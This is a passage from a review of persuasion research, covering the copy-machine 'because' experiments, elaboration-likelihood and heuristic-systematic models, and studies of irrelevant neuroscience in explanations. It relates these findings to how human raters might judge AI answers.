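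These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any reason will do. "Because I don't want to wait" has the same grammatical form as "because I'm in a rush", and differs mainly in making the speaker sound selfish. Someone following the script "favour plus reason, so comply" should treat the two alike, at least when the favour is small. A rude reason might interrupt the script, but people have to understand the reason to find it rude, and the 1978 theory held that unusual structure, not unusual meaning, made people think.

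Folkes's failure to find the original pattern is less conclusive. Her second study had only 42 people, too few to reproduce a result that was barely detectable with 120. Her studies were also only partial replications and included conditions that the original did not.

Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied the same year that her results gave them no reason to change their position that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". This is a fair description of their original claim, since they had predicted from the start that the effect would disappear with large favours. It is also much weaker than the claim most people took from the experiment. Almost any pattern of compliance would fit it unless the theory specifies in advance when people will think, and the researchers acknowledged that those conditions still needed to be specified better. *Matters of mind* (1992) gives Langer's later,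 more general definition of mindlessness as an over-reliance on past distinctions that leaves a person oblivious to what is new in a situation. This is harder to test with a copying machine, because an observer would have to know which distinctions each person had drawn before.

### Later replications

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, looked for replications and found one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues (2009). They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. In the replication, an empty reason had an effect of 0.67 compared with no reason, and a real reason had an effect of 0.69. They put the original effect of giving reasons at 0.87 for small favours and 0.13 for large ones. The replication therefore supports the effect, although Key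 and colleagues had to exclude 34 of their 163 participants.

Other results are weaker. When Heino and colleagues pooled the conditions in which Folkes's experimenters gave reasons, the effect was practically zero (−0.03). Pollock and colleagues (1998) tested small requests and found an effect of 0.43 or 0.22, depending on whether the calculation includes an additional persuasion group. In an experiment by Slugoski (1995), the effect was 0.15 for requests that people saw as small and 0.21 for those they saw as large. If anything, this is the reverse of the pattern that the script theory requires, which is a larger effect for small requests.

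Heino and colleagues also ran their own trial, with Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear an activity monitor for a week. They randomly assigned 280 students to receive text message reminders that were either plain or opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Students who received reasons wore the monitor for an average of 75.8 hours, compared with 74.7 hours for those who received plain reminders. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, which is about eight hours over the week.

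This is good evidence that adding "because" to a message does not reliably change behaviour, but weak evidence about the copying machine experiment. The students had already agreed to take part, and a week with a monitor is not a small favour. Some of them may not have read the messages, and the reasons were vague rather than empty. Heino and colleagues accept that they did not test the weaker claim that reasons help with small requests, but they suggest that research on the "because" effect may be a "degenerating research programme". This is the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of work whose proponents keep adjusting its claims to fit failures without predicting anything new. That seems too harsh on the basic effect, given the one direct replication, but it is a reasonable description of the attempts to say when the effect should occur.

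Even a reliable effect would not prove that people respond to the form of a reason. Irrational Labs, a behavioural-science consultancy, describes two field experiments by Farley and colleagues (2019) that added "Feel free to say no" to a request. Agreement to fill in a questionnaire rose from 45% to 76%, and agreement to lend a phone from 45% to 95%. The phrase gives no reason, but it may work because it is polite or because it reminds people that the choice is theirs. "Because I have to make copies" could also work partly by making a request sound less abrupt. Isolating the form of a reason would require comparing it with a phrase that is equally long and polite but gives no reason. Neither Langer and colleagues nor Folkes included that comparison.

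### Granting a favour and believing a claim

The empty reason gave people at the copying machine nothing to doubt, since they could already see that the experimenter had pages to copy. Langer and colleagues recorded only whether people let the experimenter go first. Someone could have noticed that the reason was absurd and still stepped aside, because waiting a few minutes was less trouble than arguing. The researchers conceded that people may have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters had in mind, and that their method could not rule this out.

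The experiment also did not measure discrimination, because the requests had no right or wrong answer. Measuring it would have required requests that people ought to refuse. Experiments that attach empty explanations to AI answers come closer, because participants judge whether something is true.

Field experiments have one advantage over laboratory studies, which may underestimate how much people do from habit. Langer and colleagues argued that people in a laboratory become self-conscious and think harder than they normally would. Paid raters also know that someone will use their judgments, so their position is closer to a laboratory participant's than to that of a person interrupted at a copying machine.

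At the copy machine, the empty reason lost its apparent effect when the favour was large, and people could tell how large it was because the experimenter said how many pages there were. A related prediction of dual-process models of persuasion is that people examine arguments more closely when the outcome matters to them. A person who accepts a wrong answer about a drug interaction may lose far more than someone who waits for 20 pages, but nothing in the answer makes this clear. If people start to think only when they notice what they could lose, they may read such an answer as casually as they would grant a small favour.

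## Attitude experiments on argument quality and superficial cues

Social psychologists have tested directly whether people examine reasons more closely when they have more at stake. In experiments from about 1980 onwards, they gave students a message in favour of a policy, led only half of them to expect that the policy would affect them, and then measured their attitudes to it. Two theories grew out of this work, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model. Both are called dual-process models because they describe two ways people respond to a message, either thinking through its arguments or relying on a superficial cue, such as the speaker's reputation.

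Many of these experiments varied argument quality separately from the cues, so they can show when people respond to each. Like the copying-machine experiment, they can't measure discrimination, because the proposals had no right or wrong answer.

### Two dual-process models

The elaboration likelihood model takes its name from "elaboration", the amount of careful thought a person gives to the arguments in a message. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, present it as a flow chart, which in simplified form has four steps:

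1. Does the person want to think about the message? People are more willing if the topic affects them, if they feel responsible for the verdict, or if they have a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking.
2. Can the person think about it? Distraction, a confusing message or a lack of knowledge can prevent this.
3. A person who is both willing and able weighs the arguments. Their attitude then moves in the direction of most of their thoughts, whether favourable or unfavourable. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route.
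4. A person who is unwilling or unable looks for a cue, such as an expert source or a large number of arguments. If there is one, their attitude shifts accordingly, by what Petty and Cacioppo call the peripheral route. Otherwise they keep their original attitude.

The routes are the two ends of a continuum. As people think more, argument quality should affect them more and cues should affect them less. Most of the experiments test this interaction. Petty and Cacioppo also expect attitudes formed by the central route to last longer, predict behaviour better and resist opposing arguments better.

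Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people examine all the relevant information. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as trusting credible sources or believing what most other people believe. In *The Heuristic Model of Persuasion*, Chaiken contrasts the model with theories that assume people usually think in some depth before they accept a message. People make as much effort as they need to feel confident enough, which Chaiken calls the sufficiency principle. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that people with an important task read a message carefully whether or not it conflicted with what a cue had led them to expect. People with an unimportant task did so only when there was a conflict. A casual reader may notice no such conflict in a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

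The models differ mainly in how the two kinds of processing combine. Petty and Cacioppo emphasise a trade-off, in which one gains influence as the other loses it. Chaiken's model allows both to operate at full strength. Careful reading may then override a cue that it contradicts, a cue and the arguments may add to each other's effect, or the cue may change how the reader interprets the arguments.

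### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, ran the best-known test of the trade-off. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was reconsidering its policies, and asked them to rate the broadcast quality of a recorded policy statement. The recording argued that all final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The experiment varied three things:

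- Personal relevance: the change would take effect either the next year or in ten years, long after the students had left.
- Source expertise: the statement came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.
- Argument quality: the eight arguments were either strong or weak. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

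The same man read every version aloud, and the strong and weak messages were equally long. The table gives the students' average attitudes toward the exam in standard deviations, and positive numbers are more favourable.

| | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, high school class | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, high school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
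| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments raised their attitudes by an average of 1.1 standard deviations over weak ones, while an expert source added 0.1. When it couldn't affect them, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 and source expertise 0.7. Those students were also persuaded somewhat more by weak arguments from the commission than by strong ones from the high school class, but this difference was not significant.

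A comparison group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam next year were significantly more favourable. Some of the expert's apparent influence may therefore have come from students being less favourable when the message came from the high school class.

Students who expected to be unaffected could recall as many of the arguments as the others, so they had evidently listened. Recall also did not predict agreement. The difference seems to lie in whether students evaluated what they heard, and people can repeat an explanation without having checked it.

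The students also judged the source by the arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 if he was supposedly an expert and 5.7 if he was not. The quality of his arguments made a larger difference, with ratings of 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. This supports Hahn and colleagues' suggestion that people infer expertise from a well-made argument. It also means that argument quality and source expertise are hard to separate, even in an experiment designed to do so.

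The pattern also appeared with advertisements. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary people. The endorsers mattered more to students with little involvement in the product, and the arguments mattered more to those who were highly involved. Personality can have a similar effect to involvement. In an experiment by Cacioppo and colleagues, summarised in Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, students who enjoyed thinking responded more to the strength of the arguments for a comprehensive exam than students who did not.

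### The number of arguments

Chaiken (1980) compared the effects of a message and its source. Students read either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Those who were highly involved in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments, whoever the speaker was, while those with low involvement changed theirs more for the likable speaker, however many arguments they read. In a second experiment, students with low involvement were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one.

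Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman pointed out that even the involved students might not have evaluated the arguments. They could have noticed that there were six and preferred the side with more arguments, so the 1981 experiment used eight arguments in every message.

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave students between three and nine arguments for comprehensive exams and varied the quality of the arguments. The Japanese article *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number") summarises the results. When the exam was ten years away, students responded to the number of arguments but not their quality. When it was a year away, quality mattered. Additional arguments then made a strong case more persuasive and a weak case less so, presumably because they gave attentive students more to object to. These opposite effects cancelled out, so number had no overall effect.

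Researchers can use these opposite effects to tell whether readers are evaluating the arguments. If adding weak arguments increases agreement, readers are treating length as a cue. If it reduces agreement, they are probably reading the arguments and finding them weak.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people who know little about a topic may assume that a longer message is a stronger one. In their experiment, people who could recall relevant information apparently used it to criticise a message they disagreed with, and so changed their opinions little. People who could recall less moved further towards the message.

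Even the wording of an argument can act as a cue. Howard found in 1997 that the familiar phrase "don't put all your eggs in one basket" was more persuasive than its literal equivalent, "don't risk everything on a single venture", among people who were distracted, uninvolved or low in need for cognition.

### Careful but biased reading

Careful readers can also be influenced by a source if the arguments are open to interpretation. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, had people read a description of an answering machine, the XT-100. The description came from either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a brochure from the discount store Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous. The researchers also varied how important the task seemed.

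People who thought the task unimportant went entirely by the source, even when the description was clearly strong or clearly weak. People who thought it important went by the arguments alone if these were clear and contradicted the impression given by the source. When the description was ambiguous, both the source and the arguments influenced them. Chaiken and Maheswaran found that the source had part of its effect by changing what these readers thought about the machine's features. Their thoughts were more favourable when the description came from the more credible source.

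Relying on a credible source can be reasonable. But if people read ambiguous arguments more favourably because of the source, and then treat those arguments as a separate reason to believe, they count the same evidence twice. They may also become more confident than a casual reader, because they think they have checked the details.

*The role of mood and message ambiguity in the interplay of heuristic and systematic processing* (Bohner, Chaiken and Hunyadi, 1994) found that when a message was ambiguous, a credible source influenced sad people's attitudes more than happy people's, and biased the sad people's thoughts about the message. If sadness makes people read more carefully, as many psychologists believe, this is another case in which thinking more made them more susceptible to a superficial cue.

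### What counts as a strong argument

Petty and colleagues chose the arguments for the 1981 experiment by asking other students to respond to a pool of them. They used the arguments that prompted mainly favourable thoughts as the strong ones and those that prompted mainly objections as the weak ones. Areni notes in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* that researchers using the model have generally treated argument quality as a convenient tool for experiments rather than a concept that needs explaining.

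The communication researchers Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson criticise this definition of argument quality. If a strong argument is one that persuades people who think about it, the finding that strong arguments persuade people who think about them is close to a tautology. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) addresses this criticism by comparing the original arguments with standards for good argument that do not depend on how people react.

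The pretest shows which arguments persuade people who are thinking, and the experiment tests whether the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments shrinks when the topic is irrelevant to participants. It might not have shrunk, so the interaction is not true by definition. But this result doesn't establish that involved people respond to quality and not just to plausibility. The students had no way to check whether exams had really reversed a decline in test scores, so a false statistic would have passed the pretest as easily as a true one.

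The strong and weak arguments may also differ in more than one respect. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguish an argument's strength (how probable it makes a consequence seem) from its valence (how desirable the consequence is). Higher test scores are more desirable than one friend's career, regardless of the evidence. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, therefore varied strength and valence separately, and found that arguments with strong valence were more persuasive. Some of what looks like careful evaluation of evidence in the older experiments may thus have been a preference for better outcomes, which is sensible when judging a policy but irrelevant to whether a factual answer is correct.

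O'Keefe nevertheless finds some comfort in the research, concluding in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that people are at least sometimes "more swayed by the force of the better argument". But as he points out, "better" in these experiments means more convincing to students. A wrong explanation could therefore count as a strong argument if it seems plausible, and careful readers might accept it for that reason.

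### How well the interaction holds up

The 1981 results are less certain than their frequent citation suggests. The interaction between relevance and argument quality was F(1, 137) = 6.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 and a p-value of about 0.015. The interaction between relevance and source expertise was weaker, at F(1, 137) = 3.92, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 and a p-value just below 0.05. Even if the true correlation were 0.17, an identical experiment would have only about an even chance of finding a significant interaction. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 280 students.

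A meta-analysis by Carpenter (2015), cited in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed that argument quality matters more when people think more. But *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes earlier results on personal relevance as "somewhat unstable". Its two experiments gave some support to the idea that relevance leads people to evaluate arguments without bias, though it proposes that this happens only when they know little about the topic.

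In an earlier and more critical meta-analysis, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff preferred an account based on Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention, in which a person's capacity for attention expands as a task demands more of it. An involved reader could then attend more to arguments without attending less to cues. O'Keefe's summary of the dual-process models partly answers this objection, because the models predict a change in the relative influence of arguments and cues and do not require either to lose all effect.

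### One process or two

In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) accept many of these results but reject the explanation. They argue that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people use them in the same way. "Freon destroys the ozone layer" supports a ban on freon for someone who believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned. "Dr Smith is an expert" supports the ban for someone who believes that experts are right. In each case, the person combines a general belief with a particular fact to reach a conclusion.

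Kruglanski and Thompson point out that the experiments made the cues easier to process than the arguments, which may explain why relevance affected the two differently. Petty and colleagues, for example, described the source briefly but gave eight developed arguments. In each of 13 prominent dual-process studies, the cue seemed easier to process, and in nine it also came first. Uninvolved people may have used whatever was quick to read, whether or not it was an argument.

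Kruglanski and Thompson reported experiments in which a one-page résumé presented a supporter of comprehensive exams as an expert either in higher education or in physical education for schoolchildren. In the first experiment, his expertise made no significant difference to the attitudes of students who would be unaffected by the exams. Among students who would be affected, the average attitude on a scale from −4 to 4 was 0.22 when he was an expert in higher education and −0.95 when he was an expert in physical education. Superficial cues usually show the opposite pattern, with more influence on people who are unaffected by the issue.

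Another experiment varied the length of the description and gave half the students a nine-digit number to remember while they read. All the students expected the exams to affect them. The table shows how many points more favourable they were when the supporter was an expert in higher education.

| | No number to remember | Nine-digit number to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence description | 1.1 | 1.9 |
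| One-page résumé | 1.9 | −1.1 |

Students could still use the short description despite the number, but they no longer benefited from the résumé. However, the negative figure is a problem for both theories. A distracted reader might miss that a man is an expert, but that would explain a difference near zero, not a preference for the less qualified man.

The last experiment replaced the cue with arguments. The researchers gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and varied the strength of each set separately. Making the brief arguments stronger raised attitudes from 0.93 to 2.20 among uninvolved students, but only from 1.12 to 1.32 among involved ones. Making the longer arguments stronger raised attitudes from 1.51 to 1.59 among uninvolved students and from 0.33 to 1.94 among involved ones. Like the cues in the older experiments, the brief arguments therefore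 mainly influenced uninvolved students. Since the brief arguments also came first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of order.

Defenders of the dual-process models could reply that involved readers used the résumé to interpret ambiguous arguments, as in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this by having students list their thoughts. The effect of the long résumé depended on students' thoughts about the policy in general and on new arguments they came up with, not on their reactions to the arguments in the message. The reply fits the results for the short description better, because there the source did influence students' thoughts about the message's arguments.

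The disagreement is partly about terms. Petty and Cacioppo allow that cues can be complicated and that a fact about the source can sometimes serve as an argument. But the experiments undermine the assumption that inattentive people respond only to superficial features. They may respond to a good reason if it is short enough, and may miss evidence about a source's competence if it takes effort to read.

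### Why a rater might fail to notice an error

A rater who accepts a wrong answer with a plausible explanation might lack the motivation or ability to check it, or might check it carefully but with a bias. These failures look the same in a record of the rater's choices, but persuasion research suggests that changes in pay, time and expertise should affect them differently.

| Cause of the error | Pay for accuracy | More time | More expertise |
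|---|---|---|---|
| Little motivation | Helps | Helps little without a reason to use it | Helps little if the rater does not use it |
| Too little time or attention | Helps little | Helps | Helps if it makes checking quicker |
| Too little knowledge | Helps little | Helps if the rater can look things up | Helps |
| Biased interpretation | May not help | May not help | Helps if it removes the ambiguity |

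Paying people for accuracy, like making an issue personally relevant to them, gives them a reason to evaluate the arguments. Shared responsibility could weaken that motivation. Petty and colleagues list the number of people evaluating a message among the likely influences on effort, so a rater who knows that others will judge the same answer may try less hard.

Paying people more does not give them the ability to evaluate an argument. Petty and Cacioppo say that a motivated person who lacks this ability may be "forced to rely on simple cues". Higher stakes might increase this reliance. Sorrentino and colleagues found in 1988 that people with a strong "certainty orientation" were more influenced by a source's expertise when the issue was personally relevant. Similarly, a well-paid rater who knows no chemistry could look harder for signs of competence in a chemistry answer and be more convinced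 by a wrong one.

Time and knowledge are different kinds of ability. Kruglanski and Thompson compare them to a computer's hardware and software: capacity is the attention a person has available, while capability is the knowledge they can apply. Reducing capacity makes people less sensitive to quality without necessarily making them more agreeable. In a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock, distraction increased the persuasiveness of weak arguments but reduced that of strong ones. A hurried rater might likewise accept more bad explanations and fewer good ones, so that overall acceptance barely changes while discrimination falls. (Whether raters use extra time also depends on the cost of checking.)

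Expertise is the most promising remedy for biased interpretation, because a specialist may see that a statement is plainly false when a layperson finds it ambiguous. But knowledge can also help people defend what they already believe. *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016) notes that politically sophisticated citizens tend to look for confirming evidence and to be more critical of arguments against their views. An expert rater who expects a system to be right could likewise use their expertise to fill a gap in its explanation.

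## Rating experiments on jargon and irrelevant neuroscience

A specialist can usually tell whether a technical sentence is relevant to the point, while a lay reader may notice only that it sounds scientific. Psychologists have studied this mainly by adding irrelevant sentences about the brain to explanations of human behaviour and asking people to rate the result. In these experiments, the good explanations give a cause for the behaviour, usually the one that researchers or textbooks give, and the bad ones only describe the behaviour again. The difference in quality therefore doesn't depend on readers' reactions, which is an advantage over the attitude research, where a strong argument was one that students found convincing.

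### Novices, students and experts

Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2008, in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. The experiments used 18 findings from psychology, each with a good and a bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know, which is circular. Some versions of both explanations added that, according to brain scans, the curse comes from frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This explains nothing, since any judgment about knowledge has to involve some part of the brain.

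The participants (81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts) rated how satisfying the explanations were from −3 to 3. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. Experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

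*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives the original study's average ratings, with and without neuroscience combined, as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for bad ones. In *Critiquing a Classic*, the blogger Neuroskeptic estimates that the neuroscience added about one point. If it raised only the ratings of bad explanations, the gap between good and bad shrank from roughly 1.7 points to 0.7, so readers could still tell them apart, but less well.

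Neuroskeptic doubts that knowledge of neuroscience explains the differences between the groups. The experts were 27 on average and the other participants about 20, and the groups may also have differed in education, intelligence or beliefs. Twenty-two students are too few to show much about how a neuroscience course affects people.

### Length, complexity and sentence structure

Neuroskeptic points out that the added neuroscience sentence also made the explanation longer and more complex, because readers now had a psychological explanation and a neurological one. He suggests comparing it with "double psychology", an explanation padded with more psychology instead of neuroscience.

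Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, also noticed that the circular explanation was worded differently with and without neuroscience. The plain version said that the curse of knowledge happens because people make more mistakes about others' knowledge, so "because" introduced a restatement of the finding. In the neuroscience version, "because" introduced the frontal lobe, and the restatement came in a separate sentence. Readers might have missed the circularity in that version because of the grammar, which would also explain why the neuroscience helped only bad explanations.

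Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left the explanation intact and put the irrelevant sentence after it. They also told students that all the findings came from solid research and that only the explanations varied in quality. In four experiments, they compared the effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience with that of adding irrelevant social science, irrelevant natural science or nothing. The table shows the differences in average rating on a seven-point scale.

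| | Students | Good over circular | Neuroscience over no addition | Neuroscience over social science | Neuroscience over natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 91 | 0.70 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Experiment 2 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | – |
| Experiment 3 | 96 | 0.79 | – | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Experiment 4 | 108 | 0.54 | – | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In the first experiment, an irrelevant sentence about the brain improved ratings more than a good explanation did. Such sentences helped good and circular explanations about equally in every experiment. This differed from the 2008 results, which suggests that sentence structure had contributed to the earlier pattern.

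The effect of neuroscience fell from 0.88 in the first experiment to 0.48 in the second, a bigger drop than chance would easily produce (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the published test statistics). For the second experiment, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had removed some jargon and any wording that might have explained something. For example, they changed a sentence that mentioned brain areas "previously shown to mediate attention" to say only that areas in the frontal lobe were active. Some of the larger effect in the first experiment may have come from readers who reasonably saw part of an explanation in the original wording.

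Longer explanations also get higher ratings. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that adding irrelevant social science raised ratings by 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effect of length from that of neuroscience by writing long and short explanations with and without neuroscience. They lengthened the plain ones with empty psychological wording and trimmed those that mentioned the brain. Among 204 students and 177 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, long explanations had an average rating of 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. The two effects were independent and about equally large. Good explanations were rated 0.71 higher than circular ones.

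### Why the brain in particular

Irrelevant neuroscience could impress readers because it uses jargon, because natural science has prestige, or because people think of the brain as the cause of behaviour. To test the effect of jargon, Weisberg and colleagues gave one group explanations with simple phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and another group the same explanations with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The two groups' ratings did not differ, and mentioning the brain raised ratings in both. The effect therefore did not require jargon, although these short explanations had room for only a little of it.

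Prestige doesn't explain much either. Students in Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' experiments admired biology, chemistry and genetics far more than the social sciences, but they rated explanations with irrelevant natural science only 0.20 points higher than those with irrelevant social science in the third experiment, and slightly lower in the fourth. One of the natural-science sentences linked self-knowledge to "epigenetic changes in the structure of DNA", which sounds at least as scientific as a mention of the frontal lobes. Another group of students judged the natural-science sentences at least as suitable for an academic publication as the neuroscience ones.

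Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that people treat the brain as the engine of the mind, so a statement about the brain seems to explain behaviour in a way that one about DNA does not. They accept that readers may have found neuroscience more relevant to psychology, and that relevance is part of an argument's quality. This concession is serious because a brain area is a sensible place to look for the cause of a mental process, even if naming the area does not by itself explain the process.

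Hopkins and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Väth and colleagues, found that people prefer explanations across several sciences when they include irrelevant reductive information, meaning details from a more fundamental science. A general preference for such details doesn't easily explain why genetics did so badly in the psychology experiments, because genetics is also more fundamental than psychology. People may prefer details from the level just below the one being explained, but these experiments don't establish that.

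Sometimes the supposedly irrelevant information may be good evidence. Christian Jarrett made this objection in The Psychologist to a study that added neuroscience to articles about education. The neuroscience came from real research and agreed with the psychological findings, so readers had some reason to find the articles more credible. The objection applies less to the sentence about the frontal lobe, because participants had to judge whether it helped explain the curse of knowledge, not whether the curse was real.

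People also have related preferences that don't involve neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that they favour explanations that mention more causes or add an empty label for the phenomenon. Such a label is like the empty reason given at the copying machine.

### Choosing between two explanations

If neuroscience makes every explanation seem better by the same amount, it raises ratings without affecting which of two similar explanations people prefer. But it could change their preference when only the worse explanation mentions the brain. Weisberg and colleagues tested this by showing 260 people a good and a circular explanation side by side and asking which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option.

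| Which explanations mentioned the brain | Good explanation chosen |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

Picking one of the three options at random would have been right 33% of the time, so people could tell the explanations apart even in the hardest condition. But they chose the good explanation about 12 percentage points less often when only the other explanation mentioned the brain than when neither did. Most of this drop came from the students. The online workers chose the good explanation about as often in either case, although they did worse than those who saw neuroscience in both explanations.

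Participants also gave reasons for their choices. One student preferred an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another complained that a mention of the frontal lobe "just states where the processing is occurring".

People rarely compare explanations directly in everyday life, as Weisberg and colleagues note, but raters of AI answers often do. A technical detail in only one of two answers could sway a rater's choice even if it would hardly change the scores the rater gave each answer separately.

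Careful thinking offered little protection against irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students logic problems and questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. In three of the four experiments, students who did well on at least some of these tests were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But doing well did not reliably reduce the influence of neuroscience in any of the experiments. Readers can spot a circular argument by paying attention to what the words say, but to recognise that a brain area is irrelevant they may also need some idea of what a neurological explanation would have to contain.

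### Pictures of brains

Many commentators assumed that pictures of brain scans would be even more persuasive than words. Their main evidence was a 2008 paper by David McCabe and Alan Castel. In its third experiment, people read a news article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals" and rated their agreement with its conclusion from 1 to 4. Adding a picture of a brain raised agreement by 0.26 points.

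Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result but couldn't reproduce it reliably. They ran ten replications with 1,971 people and combined them with the original data, which gave an effect of 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that adding a brain image to a sentence about neuroscience raised ratings by a negligible 0.05 points.

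One possible explanation was that the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. To check, Michael and colleagues repeated the part of the 2008 experiments that used bad explanations, in five samples totalling 797 people. In the new and original results combined, irrelevant neuroscience still raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The average effect in the five new samples alone was about 0.34 points, roughly a third of Neuroskeptic's estimate for the original study. The neuroscience text therefore does raise ratings, but by less than the original study suggested.

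The results for text and pictures are compatible. The article about criminals already discussed brain scans, so readers may have responded to the neuroscience before they looked at the picture. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain image may be no more helpful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are. In another of McCabe and Castel's experiments, the picture showed which parts of the temporal lobe were active, while the bar chart used as a control gave only the total. Some of the picture's apparent influence in that experiment could have been a reasonable response to the extra evidence.

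### How large the effect is

Bennett and McLaughlin, whose meta-analysis Väth and colleagues cite, pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations from non-experts. The average effect was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), measured as Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d but corrects for small samples. The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −0.22 to 0.72. Without eight outlying studies, the average fell to 0.20.

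The effect was larger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when they saw only one kind (0.18), again excluding the outliers. Most readers of a newspaper or website see only one version, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday reading.

The effect of neuroscience also depended on what researchers measured. In experiments where each person saw only one kind of material, adding neuroscience had an effect of 0.28 on satisfaction, judged quality and felt understanding, enough to move an average explanation above about 61% of those without it. The effect on how convinced people were was only 0.09, enough to move an average explanation above about 54%. In mock trials, brain evidence sometimes led to lighter sentences but often made no difference to the verdict.

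The low figure for conviction is weak evidence about the effect of adding irrelevant sentences, because 11 of the 18 experiments behind it were about brain images. Those 11, which Michael and colleagues combined in their analysis, tested whether a picture adds anything to an article already full of neuroscience. The other seven also found small effects, between −0.08 and 0.12, so the low figure has some support beyond the image experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed the difference between outcomes only after looking at the data, so it needs a fresh test. They also found fewer small studies with null results than they expected, which could mean that researchers had left some unpublished and that the true effects are smaller still.

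Effects on satisfaction and conviction may also differ because of the task. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found large effects on ratings after telling students that every finding was true, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the findings. An experiment that asks participants to judge whether an answer is correct is more like those on conviction, and could well find weaker effects.

### The role of expertise

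The best recent evidence on expertise comes from two studies by Väth and colleagues. The first was a classroom exercise in Göttingen, where 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2 between 2008 and 2022. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Irrelevant neuroscience lowered ratings of the good explanation and barely raised ratings of the bad one. It still made the two harder to tell apart, because the gap between their average ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.21.

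This result may not apply to other readers. The students did the exercise during a lecture on good scientific practice, in a session about clear communication, so they may have been unusually alert to clutter. Results also varied widely from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part, whereas the original study had 81 novices and 22 students.

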